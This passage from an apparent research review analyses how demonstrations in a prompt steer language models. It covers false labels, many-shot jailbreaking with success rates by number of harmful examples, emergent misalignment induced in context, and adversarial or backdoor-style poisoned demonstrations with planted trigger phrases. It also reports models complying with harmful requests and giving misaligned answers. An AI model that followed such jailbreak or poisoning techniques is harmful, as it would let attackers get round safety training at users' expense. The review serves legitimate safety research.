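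We should expect this if each label adds evidence for one side or the other. Pure retrieval predicts no such change of direction, and a vote that depends only on the share of labels predicts no effect of length. But performance mostly levelled off after eight demonstrations, while a simple running total would have kept growing. This plateau fits better with a total that discounts evidence, or with attention heads that divide a fixed amount of attention.

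Wang, Tse and Zhu also graded the models against a consistent false rule, and every model scored better with demonstrations of the rule than with none. This contradicts the claim that small models ignore permuted labels. But a good classifier scores very badly on a reversed test without demonstrations, so even a move to random guessing would raise its score.

It is easier to change a model's labels by fine-tuning than by prompting. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone did very poorly when "yes" and "no" were swapped, while fine-tuning on examples did much better. If a prompt acted like a short training run, we might expect the two methods to give more similar results, although fine-tuning can take far more steps.

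Evidence on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, is indirect. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that even correct worked solutions made them less accurate. One demonstration lowered scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered them by up to 35. A test with false demonstrations therefore has to use correct demonstrations as its baseline, not an empty prompt. Otherwise, researchers will attribute to the errors harm that any demonstration would do.

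Li, Liu and colleagues tested frontier models with prompts containing pseudo-scientific theories, and the models often followed the theories' false rules. The prompts did not vary the share of false demonstrations, so the results cannot show where a crossover occurs.

### Slope, threshold or plateau

The experiments that vary the share of misleading demonstrations produced several different curves:

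| | Demonstrations | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 16 | Wrong labels | Nearly flat in most cases |
| Yoo and colleagues | Same procedure | Wrong labels | Average loss of 0.3 points per percentage point |
| Wei and colleagues | 32 | Reversed labels | Fairly flat for small models, far below 50% for large ones |
| Wang, Tse and Zhu | 4 to 32 | Wrong labels | Extra demonstrations help at 25% wrong and hurt at 75% |

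In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave models 15 demonstrations of simple tasks, such as naming the next letter or the first item of a list, and made some of the answers wrong. Accuracy barely changed until about 40% of the answers were wrong, then fell quickly. Up to about the same point, task vectors for the same task differed less from each other than from those for other tasks, but beyond it the vectors for different tasks started to become harder to tell apart.

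This fits retrieval from a summary that averages the demonstrations, but it fits an ideal Bayesian observer less well. When nine of 15 answers are wrong at random, the other six still follow the true rule, while the wrong ones are mostly inconsistent with each other. An observer that expected errors should easily identify the right rule.

The drop can come even later when the demonstrations are correct but misleading. Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary film reviews as they edited more of the 32 demonstrations:

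| Edited demonstrations | 0 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 94.7% | 88.2% | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 96.9% | 94.9% | 88.6% | 66.0% |

Eight unedited reviews were enough to keep both models above 88%. A vote weighted by similarity could explain this, because the unedited reviews are more like the query. Four unedited reviews would balance 28 edited ones if their matching scores were higher by ln(28/4), about 1.9. But the labels here are true, so the curve may be different with reversed labels.

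Liu found the most abrupt change by making the labels one-sided. Given eight demonstrations, models had to decide whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. Qwen3-8B recognised 86% of dogs when the labels were balanced, 42% when seven of the eight were "cat", and none when all eight were. The last step removes the word "dog" from the demonstrations, so copying heads cannot copy it. Llama-3.2-1B still represented the right answer in its middle layers and lost it only in later ones, much as Halawi and colleagues had seen in GPT-J.

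In a related test, the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, and four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this result contradicts the Bayesian account, but a Bayesian model could also infer that the answers come from that list of words. One-sided labels also make it hard to separate the influence of the rule from that of the most common label.

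Some tasks have no plateau. Jiao and colleagues corrupted one demonstration in a task that required models to infer an arithmetic operation. Most of the resulting errors followed the corrupted rule rather than being random (81% for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B). A single sum can reveal a whole rule, unlike a single odd film review.

The curve of accuracy against the share of false labels varies across these results. For ordinary classification, average accuracy usually falls gradually or stays nearly flat, though in large models it can fall well below 50%. A flat curve favours retrieval, or copying limited by the meaning of the label words. None of these experiments on language models shows a clean, sharp fall when about half the labels are false, which would favour simple Bayesian inference, gradient descent or a vote among random reviews.

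Averaging across queries may be hiding sudden flips, as it can with the persona curves. Researchers would have to follow L for individual queries to tell whether the answers flip suddenly at different points or all change gradually.

The way performance is measured can also create a plateau, because a small shift in a model's output changes a predicted number but changes a predicted class only if it crosses the decision boundary. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on an artificial classification task. The models classified new points perfectly with 20% of the context labels reversed, and still generalised well at 40%. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), the models predicted numbers, and adding noise to 10 of 39 labels markedly worsened their predictions.

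The classification models had also memorised the false labels in their context while classifying new points correctly. This fits the prediction that one corrupted example matters most for queries very close to it. Most of these experiments reverse labels at random, which almost never tests such queries.

### Why false labels are a mild attack

A reader can easily see that a film review saying "The whole cast is superb" has been wrongly labelled negative, and an ordinary sentiment classifier could flag it. The true but misleading demonstrations of Qiu and colleagues would pass the same check. An attacker who optimises one example may also need far fewer corrupted examples than one who reverses labels at random, so the crossover points above are not a lower limit on what an attack requires.

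A successful manipulation in these tests produces little more than a wrong label, and the user may have wanted the model to follow the examples. Results with arbitrary symbols suggest that models that readily learn reversed labels are often better at learning unfamiliar tasks in general. Low accuracy in these tests can therefore reflect a useful ability as well as a weakness.

The prior is different too. Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests, but they don't normally train it to refuse to use "positive" in a new way, even though it has a strong prior about what the word means. Wolf and colleagues suggest that training against harmful requests may lower the prior on harmful conduct while making each instance of it stronger evidence. We therefore can't infer how many demonstrations of harmful conduct a model would resist from the number of reversed labels it resists.

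## Tests with demonstrations of harmful conduct

When every demonstration in a prompt shows conduct that developers have trained the model to avoid, only the model's prior counteracts the attack. The theories disagree about how many demonstrations such an attack needs, whether adding more keeps strengthening it, and whether the conduct should spread to topics that no demonstration covers.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

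*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested prompts containing up to 256 demonstrations of an assistant misbehaving. The models were Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B, all long since superseded. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic attitudes, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models give the unwanted answers.

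Most of the other experiments used Claude 2.0. It insulted users who had asked harmless questions more than half the time after about eight demonstrations, and more than 90% of the time after 256. Harmful requests took many more demonstrations. The table gives the attack success rate for four kinds of request, as judged by a classifier that was about 98% accurate on hand-labelled responses:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
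|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The number of demonstrations needed for a 50% success rate on a single model ranged from about eight to more than 205. Wolf and colleagues estimate that some prompt of two to seven sentences would be enough for Llama models. These results come from different models, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that ordinary demonstrations carry much less evidence than the best possible text.

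Success rates reveal little while they are close to zero, so Anil and colleagues also measured the log-loss. This is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to a particular harmful response. It is zero if the model is certain to give that response, and 0.69 if the probability is one half. Averaged over many queries, the loss followed a power law:

average loss = C·n^(−s) + F

Here n is the number of demonstrations, C sets the height of the curve, s sets how fast it falls, and F is its lower limit. If F is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, and with s = 0.5, halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations.

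Anil and colleagues found that the same power law described ordinary learning from demonstrations on six question-answering and reasoning datasets unrelated to safety. They used the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. They took the result as some evidence that harmful and useful demonstrations work through the same mechanisms. If so, it may be hard to stop a model learning from harmful demonstrations without damaging its ability to learn from useful ones. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law for harmful responses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

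Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper curves, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability of a harmful response. In an older family with up to 52 billion weights, however, a formula with the same steepness for every model size fitted the results on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), but not on the psychopathy questions.

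### What safety training did to the curve

Anil and colleagues followed models through supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good ones. Both kinds of safety training made harmful responses less likely at the start, but additional demonstrations still raised their probability, and no less steeply than before.

Training aimed directly at the attack gave the same result. Anil and colleagues trained models to respond harmlessly after up to ten harmful demonstrations, then tested them with up to about 30. The curve rose, but its slope hardly changed. When the demonstrations were harmless, by contrast, the slope fell to about zero after supervised fine-tuning, because the model already gave harmless answers without them.

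A higher curve still offers considerable protection. If the floor is zero, reaching a given loss t takes (C/t)^(1/s) demonstrations, so doubling C multiplies the number needed by 4 if s = 0.5 and by 16 if s = 0.25. That might satisfy a developer who limits the length of prompts. But anything that lowers the curve again also reduces the number needed, and Anil and colleagues found that combining the demonstrations with another kind of attack could lower it.

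A lower prior would raise the curve, but on its own it should also have changed the slope. Suppose that before safety training, doubling the number of demonstrations reduces the loss from 100 to 90. A lower prior adds the same amount to the loss at every prompt length, as long as the unwanted behaviour is still unlikely. If it adds 50, the loss now falls from 150 to 140, a drop of 7% instead of 10%, and the line on logarithmic axes becomes flatter. To keep the original slope, the loss would have to fall to 135, so the same demonstrations would have to raise the log-probability by 15 instead of 10.

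Taken literally, an unchanged slope therefore means that safety training made each demonstration stronger evidence. Wolf and colleagues conjectured this after finding a fivefold increase in their measure of evidence per sentence. The support is tentative because the loss on a written response also depends on its exact wording. The loss on the harmful requests reached several hundred, far more than uncertainty about whether to comply could explain. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's word choice more or less predictable in general, but Anil and colleagues found that adjusting for this removed only a small part of the increase.

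### Constant evidence does not give a power law

If each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, the loss should eventually fall much faster than a power law. The loss is ln(1 + e^−L), where L is the log-odds, and this is close to e^−L once L is well above zero. Each further demonstration then divides the loss by a constant factor, whereas under a power law the number of demonstrations has to double to do that.

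There are at least two ways to repair the Bayesian prediction. One is to discount later evidence, as Bigelow and colleagues do in their crossover formula. The other keeps the evidence constant for each query but lets some queries respond faster than others. In the table, all three curves start at a loss of 6 with no demonstrations and reach even odds, a loss of 0.69, at 36:

| Demonstrations | Constant evidence | Discounted evidence (α = 0.5) | Mixture of rates |
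|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 0.21 |
| 256 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00005 | 0.11 |

Only the last column settles into a power law, with the loss roughly halving at each doubling. To derive it, suppose the loss on each query falls as C·e^(−rn), where the rate r differs between queries. If the rates follow a gamma distribution (a standard distribution for positive quantities) with shape s and mean s/n₀, the average over all queries is exactly:

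average loss = C·(1 + n/n₀)^(−s)

The last column uses C = 6, s = 1 and n₀ = 4.7. Apart from the floor, this is the "bounded power law" that Anil and colleagues found more accurate at small numbers of demonstrations. They chose it because it fit the data, not because they had derived it from a mixture. Deriving it from a mixture involves a simplification, since a Bayesian model's loss falls exponentially only after the crossover. But the derivation shows how a power law can describe an average without describing any single query. The easy queries soon contribute almost nothing to the average, so it then mostly reflects the hard ones.

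The discounted curve bends downward on logarithmic axes, but much less than the constant-evidence curve. A single query would follow a true power law only if the *n*th demonstration added evidence of about s/n, so that the hundredth counted for a hundredth as much as the first. The total evidence would then grow only as s·ln n.

The choice between these explanations matters because it determines how much protection a low prior gives. The table adds evidence that shrinks as 1/n to the earlier comparison of log prior odds of −6 and −12:

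| Evidence from each demonstration | Crossover at −6 | Crossover at −12 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1 unit each | 6 | 12 |
| Discounted, α = 0.5 | 36 | 144 |
| Shrinking as 1/n | About 400 | About 160,000 |

If the evidence from the nth demonstration shrinks as 1/n, safety training that lowers the prior on a behaviour could mean that no practical prompt could elicit it. If the power law instead comes from a mixture of easy and hard queries, the same training means that the easiest queries, which an attacker would choose, need only a few more demonstrations.

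The correlation of 0.98 that Bigelow and colleagues obtained cannot settle this because they compared probabilities, and losses of 0.005 and 0.00005 both correspond to probabilities above 99%.

For Claude 2.0, the log-odds of success rose less between 64 and 128 demonstrations than between 32 and 64 in all four categories. For deceptive requests, they rose by 0.95 from 32 to 64 and by 0.59 from 64 to 128. The discounted formula with α between 0 and 1 predicts a larger increase at each doubling, and if evidence shrinks as 1/n, the increases should be equal. Averaging over queries with very different crossover points could explain the smaller increase. So could a discount with α above 1, which would mean that no number of demonstrations could elicit some behaviours. As with false labels, telling these explanations apart would require results for individual queries.

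Anil and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a simplified transformer. One attention head averages a vector from each demonstration, and later layers use the average to answer the query, much like a task vector. The average of n random vectors has a squared error proportional to 1/n, so the success rate approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the measured exponent varied with model size.

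Gradient descent can also produce a power law. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats many-shot jailbreaking as implicit optimisation. When gradient descent fits a linear predictor, different components of the predictor's error shrink exponentially at different rates. If extra demonstrations act like extra steps, the sum of these components can resemble a power law, as with the mixture of queries. A power law is therefore evidence against constant evidence on every query, but it does not show which of the four accounts is correct.

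### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve directly from Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, a demonstrated behaviour (+) competes with one alternative (−), and the probability of the next demonstrated answer after n examples is:

P = (ρ₊·P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊·P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn))

The prior probabilities of the two behaviours are ρ₊ and ρ₋. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that each behaviour gives to a demonstrated answer. K is the learning efficiency, so with K = 0.5, two demonstrations count as one. If ρ₊ = 1%, P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.1 and K = 1, the formula puts the probability of such an answer at 11% with no demonstrations, 46% after two and 80% after three. With K = 0.1, it takes 30 demonstrations to reach 80%.

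K slows learning by the same factor at every prompt length, so later examples count as much as earlier ones. The log-odds between the behaviours are ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn·ln(P₊/P₋), which is linear in n. This is the constant-evidence model, except that the probability levels off at P₊ instead of 1.

Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small transformers trained on GINC, the artificial dataset of Xie and colleagues. The dataset's five sources were equally common in training, and the fitted priors were roughly equal too. This is a valuable check because nobody knows the true prior for language models. K generally rose with example length, as expected if longer examples carry more evidence.

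They compared the formula with the two power laws and with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped in the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average probability:

| | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GINC, fitted to all points | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| GINC, last 95% predicted from first 5% | 6.2 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
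| GINC, after supervised fine-tuning | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| GINC, after preference training | 8.5 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Seven language models | 16.8 | 16.4 | 16.0 | 16.3 |

The Bayesian formula has a clear advantage only when it predicts results for long prompts from results for short ones, and that test used data from the kind of process the formula assumes. Even in that test, the advantage depends on a simplification that gives several probabilities the same value. Without the simplification, the error was 18.2%.

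Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, on two reasoning benchmarks, three personality tests and a set of many-shot prompts they built from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The logistic curve had a lower error than the Bayesian formula on every model, and the bounded power law had a lower error than the Bayesian formula on six of the seven. The Bayesian formula had a lower average error than the bounded power law only because of Gemma 7B. The differences are small, and most are not statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian inference but do not prove it.

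They also measured error in probabilities rather than log-loss. A curve based on constant evidence can therefore fit well even though it predicts the wrong shape near its plateau, where Anil and colleagues saw a power law.

### What post-training changed in the fit

Arora and colleagues then trained the small GINC models to favour one of the five sources, to see which parts of the formula changed. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the prior abruptly to the favoured source after a certain amount of training, and larger models needed more. Enough training also lowered P₊ for the other sources, so the models had become worse at those tasks as well as less likely to perform them.

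Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one continuation to another, had a larger effect. It lowered P₊ even for the favoured source, and all four formulas fitted less well as training progressed. Light post-training can therefore resemble a change of prior, while heavier training alters what the model can do once it has inferred the task.

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version had lower fitted priors for the personality traits and the HarmBench behaviours, but enough demonstrations still brought the probability of those behaviours close to its maximum. They conclude that alignment made harmful behaviour less likely at the start but did not make it harder to learn.

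The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. In their formula, the demonstrated behaviour eventually prevails whenever K is positive, even if training has made learning ten times slower. Their main results include K after pretraining but not after either kind of fine-tuning. The curves from Anil and colleagues are better evidence on speed, and they show no slowing.

### Spread to other harmful topics

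Anil and colleagues also gave Claude 2.0 requests that didn't match the topic of the demonstrations. For deceptive requests, demonstrations that all concerned discrimination had no effect, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception. For most other target categories, a mix that left out the target was less effective than matching demonstrations, but its success rate still rose steadily with the number of demonstrations.

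Copying an agreeable style of reply doesn't explain this, because the discrimination demonstrations showed that style too. Inference about a general disposition explains it better. A model that always complies on one topic may just be prejudiced on that topic, but compliance on several topics suggests that it will comply with anything.

Suppose the model treats the demonstrations' topics as a random sample from the topics the disposition covers. If a broad disposition covers four equally common topics and a narrow one covers only one of them, each demonstration on that topic is four times as likely under the narrow disposition. Each one therefore adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to the log-odds of the narrow disposition over the broad one. More demonstrations on one topic should then make misconduct on that topic more likely and misconduct on other topics less likely.

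Similarity could also explain the result, because a varied set is more likely to include demonstrations close to a deceptive request, and an attention head that copies by meaning could rely on those few examples. To separate the explanations, experimenters would need to remove the demonstrations closest to each query and see whether the effect remains.

### Harmful advice and unrelated questions

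Harmful demonstrations can also change a model's answers to harmless questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and first observed it in models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples. Afonin and colleagues later reported that examples in a prompt can also cause it, and they explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with eight demonstrations of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. The model then answered 64 questions on other topics, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers. Over ten separate sets of demonstrations, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after the financial advice and 32.3% after the sports advice. The rates were nearly as high on the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, health and crime, at 28.6% and 31.4%.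 Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each answer confirmed the effect.

When the same harmful text appeared as documents to consult, fewer than 1% of answers to the 64 questions were misaligned. Liu and colleagues used one set of financial advice to separate the possible causes. When they kept the question-and-answer layout but presented the exchanges as other people's cases, 0.8% of answers were misaligned. When they presented the text as documents but asked the model to continue in the same manner, 68.0% were misaligned. The same request had no effect when the documents contained sound advice.

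Copying does not easily explain this, since the other people's cases contained the same harmful text in a similar layout. Inference about the assistant's character fits better, because a stranger's bad advice is weak evidence of how the assistant behaves. Following an instruction would explain the 68%, but the original demonstrations contained no such instruction.

The source of the text also mattered, more for some models than others. When explicitly asked to continue, Gemini gave misaligned answers in 52.4% of cases if the financial advice appeared as its own earlier replies and in 44.8% if it appeared as tool output. For xAI's Grok 4.1, the rates were 35.2% and 1.0%. An attacker who controls only a web page or a tool result may therefore have much less influence on some models than a user does. None of the four accounts, as stated, distinguishes between sources. A system message that marked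 the material as untrusted evidence reduced Gemini's rate to zero in the attacks tested, but Liu and colleagues did not try attacks designed to overcome it.

Longer sets of demonstrations produced fewer misaligned answers, the opposite of the effect in many-shot jailbreaking. With financial advice, the misaligned share of Gemini's answers was about 40% after two, four or eight demonstrations, 27.4% after 16 and 7.8% after 64. The Bayesian argument about narrow samples predicts such a decline, since 64 demonstrations on one topic add 89 to the log-odds of the narrow disposition in the example above. But Liu and colleagues report that refusals rose in longer prompts, which suggests that the model may instead have recognised something suspicious. They used only one set of demonstrations, so its particular contents could also explain the decline. If the narrow disposition is the reason, Gemini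 should keep giving reckless financial advice while its other answers improve.

### A persona or a similarity

A broad effect can have a cause other than a persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data. They measured the distance between each test question and the training examples in the base model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give more malicious answers to questions closer to the training examples. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. They also found that the effects differed fundamentally from those of a change of persona.

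The gradient-descent account predicts that pattern for corrupted examples, whose influence should extend as far as the inputs resemble each other. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result may not carry over to prompts. Liu and colleagues found a positive effect on only 21 of the 35 most distant questions after financial advice and 22 after sports advice. This fits a gradual decline with distance, but it also fits a persona that doesn't show in the answers to some questions. Even an explicit description of a misaligned persona produced misaligned answers only 68.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for the eight demonstrations in the same experiment. Nobody outside Google could measure the distances for Gemini's questions, but the same test is possible on any open model that shows the effect.

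Finding such a model may be difficult. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, some with as many as 128 demonstrations, and found no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents. Most of the models refused or became incoherent. Among larger commercial models, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the financial demonstrations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% after documents. After demonstrations of false beliefs, the rates were 12.5% for Grok and 6.2% for Kimi.

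OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 responses from each in each condition. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of around 10%, close to Grok's. The screens tested whether misconduct spreads to unrelated questions after eight demonstrations, but not whether hundreds of demonstrations would still make these models comply with harmful requests, as happened with Claude 2.0.

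## Tests with a few specially altered examples

Many-shot jailbreaking usually takes dozens of ordinary demonstrations, but an attacker who optimises the text can need far fewer. In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) sent 200 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-2-7B chat model. The attack success rate was 1.5% without demonstrations, 4.0% with four harmful demonstrations, and 54.5% when the researchers added a few optimised tokens to each of the four. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so some of the successes may have been useless replies.

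Classification tasks are more informative about the mechanism because an attacker can alter the inputs and leave every label correct, so any harm must come from the changes to the inputs.

### Small changes to the wording

In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed letters and words in the demonstrations but not the labels or the query. They kept each altered text close to the original in meaning, and human annotators judged about 90% of the examples they checked to be coherent, grammatical and fluent. The attack required access to the model's probabilities for the possible labels and a separate search for each query. With eight demonstrations, it reduced LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 92.2% to 40.2% on film reviews and from 77.8% to 1.8% on a task with 14 topics.

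Wang and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make a model less robust. On film reviews, their attack's success rate against LLaMA-7B rose from 41.9% with one demonstration to 56.4% with eight, but accuracy under attack was about 40% in both cases. The success rate covers only queries that the model gets right before the attack, and it rose because eight demonstrations increased the number of those queries. On the other three datasets, accuracy under attack fell with more demonstrations, but longer prompts also gave the attack more text to change.

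The attack by Zhou and colleagues requires full access to the model's weights and aims for one particular answer. On film reviews the target was "positive", so accuracy on hostile reviews shows how well it worked. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024:

| Demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0% | 91.6% | 81.0% |
| Attack modelled on Wang and colleagues | 84.6% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
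| Optimised extra tokens | 73.4% | 8.2% | 0% |

With eight altered demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B called every review positive. A version of the 2023 attack did not produce the target answer, although it lowered accuracy on favourable reviews by 11 to 15 percentage points. The model therefore resisted this version of the attack but not a stronger search.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, assumed an attacker who doesn't know the query, the model or the layout of the prompt. They changed up to five words, characters or tokens in each example, aiming to shift as far as possible the activations at the end of the prompt, where researchers find task vectors. With five examples, replacing words with synonyms lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on film reviews from 88.6% to 18.5%, while random labels lowered it only to 82.1%.

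If the changes had only hidden the task, accuracy should have stayed near 50%. It was 18.5%, so the model must have reversed many of its answers or given answers that were neither label, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. Answers outside the label set would suggest that the model had retrieved the wrong task. But the attack's success is only weak evidence for retrieval, because under every account the model needs those activations to produce an answer.

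GPT-4 was more resistant to the altered examples, which He et al. prepared using Llama-2-7B because they had no access to GPT-4's weights. Averaged over five datasets, synonym substitutions lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 85.7% to 75.1%, and random labels lowered it to 81.5%.

They also tested Llama-2-7B on prompts with five examples drawn at random from a pool that was only partly altered. Accuracy on film reviews fell by about 7 points when 10% of the pool was altered and by 15 points when 20% was. These prompts contained on average 0.5 and 1 altered examples, respectively, so each altered example lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Altering all five lowered it by 70 points, or 14 per example. The average harm therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of altered examples, without the plateau that false labels often produce. Because every prompt had five examples, the result doesn't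 show whether the harm depends on the number of altered examples or on their share of the prompt.

*BAM-ICL*, a 2025 follow-up by Chu, Zhao and colleagues, changed at most three tokens per example and kept the labels. With 12 film-review examples, the attack succeeded 52.7% of the time on a model with 1.3 billion weights and 42.1% of the time on one with 30 billion. With three examples, the rates were only about five percentage points lower. Spreading the changes evenly across the 12 examples lowered the 42.1% rate to 31.9%, which suggests that some examples have much more influence than others. Another test in the paper found success rates of up to 99% with similar changes, so the trends are more reliable than the exact rates. The paper describes an attacker without access to the model's weights, but the attack's search uses gradients, so it needs the weights of either the target or a suitable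 substitute.

### A planted association

In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) added the same unrelated phrase to four to six of the 10 to 12 demonstrations. The altered demonstrations all had the same label, which was correct. The attack works only if the phrase also appears in the query, so the attacker must control some of the query's text. A second version changes the words that introduce the label and does not alter the query's own text.

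The planted phrase made OPT-6.7B give the attacker's label to 99.8% of film reviews from the other class, and the much larger Falcon-180B to 86.6%. When the phrase appeared only in the query, OPT-6.7B gave that label to 2.6% of them, so it had learned the association from the demonstrations. Its accuracy on reviews without the phrase hardly changed (91.2% before the attack and 91.3% after), so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

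Zhao and colleagues also report a 92.7% success rate on GPT-4 in a summarising task. In that task they changed the demonstrated answers as well, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 is vulnerable to demonstrations with correct answers.

### Correct demonstrations of an unsuitable kind

Qiu and colleagues used two kinds of edit, neither optimised against a particular model. The first reverses the sentiment of film reviews and changes the labels to match, which sharply lowered two Llama models' accuracy on ordinary reviews. As starting points, Qiu and colleagues quote the models' scores without any demonstrations, 96.4% for Llama-2-7B and 98.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. With 32 unedited demonstrations, the models scored 100% and 98.9%, so the full loss is slightly larger than the loss measured from the quoted starting points.

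The second kind of edit leaves the answer unchanged. Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to logic problems and reordered the premises, and they added irrelevant numbers to mathematics problems. The test questions themselves were unedited:

| Task and model | No demonstrations edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|
| Hard logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Hard logic, Qwen2.5-14B | 74.5% | 67.6% |
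| Hard logic, Gemma-4-31B | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Hard logic, Qwen3.5-27B | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Complex mathematics, Llama-2-7B | 50.5% | 28.2% |
| Complex mathematics, Llama-2-70B | 53.4% | 55.9% |

In some of these cases, the edited demonstrations still helped, but less than the original ones. Qwen2.5-14B scored 56.5% on the hard logic problems without demonstrations and considerably higher with edited ones.

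Edited demonstrations lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews but usually raised it on edited ones. When the queries were edited reviews, replacing 32 ordinary demonstrations with 32 edited ones raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 48.0% to 88.7% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 37.3% to 99.2%. Two of the smallest recent models, Gemma-4-2B and Qwen3.5-2B, became less accurate on edited reviews too, so matching the demonstrations to the query does not always raise accuracy.

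### Which accounts allow harm without false labels

Correct demonstrations cannot mislead a Bayesian model that treats only labels as evidence. In our film-review calculation, each correct label subtracts 2.2 from the log-odds of the reversed rule, no matter how someone has edited the review. The Bayesian account can explain the harm only if the form of the text is also evidence. The theory of Xie and colleagues allows this because every token contributes. A prompt full of negated reviews could then be evidence of a source in which praise usually comes with a negation. Qiu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but call it an abstraction rather than a complete account of the mechanism.

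Suppose a prompt has six favourable and six hostile reviews, and the planted phrase appears in five of the hostile ones. Every label fits the ordinary sentiment rule, so only the placement of the phrase is evidence for an association. If the phrase were placed at random, all five copies would fall on hostile reviews in only 1 of 132 prompts. A rule that restricts the phrase to hostile reviews therefore gains ln 132, or 4.9, in log-odds, which just overcomes prior odds of 99 to 1 against it (4.6). Four copies would add only 3.5. However, a Bayesian model could learn that the phrase goes with hostile reviews and still classify a plainly favourable review as positive. To predict that the attack succeeds, we also need to assume that the phrase outweighs the rest of the review.

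Copying explains the planted phrase more directly, because the phrase makes the query resemble the demonstrations with the attacker's label. Suppose matching the query's sentiment raises a review's score by 1.7, as we estimated for broad categories from Olsson and colleagues' results. In the same prompt, ignoring the model's prior, the attacker's label wins the vote if matching the phrase raises the score by about 1.9. If only one review contained the phrase, the match would have to add 3.3. Heads that match exact tokens could raise the score that much. The success rate on OPT-6.7B also ranged from 20% to 99.8% depending on where the phrase was placed in the text, which fits matching token sequences better than simply counting how often the phrase and label occur together.

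Similarity also explains the results with edited film reviews. An edited review shares most of its words with the original but has the opposite label, so it affects a head that matches wording much as a reversed label would. When Qiu and colleagues made the edited reviews less similar in form to the originals, the harm was smaller at low shares of edited demonstrations. But neither Llama model scored well below 50% when every demonstration was edited, as a model that relied only on wording should have, so meaning must also have influenced the answers.

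The gradient descent theory also allows these effects. A planted phrase predicts the label in the examples, so the temporary predictor gives it a weight, and that weight has no effect on queries without the phrase. Li and colleagues had already derived that correctly labeled examples can harm the prediction when they resemble the query but have the opposite label.

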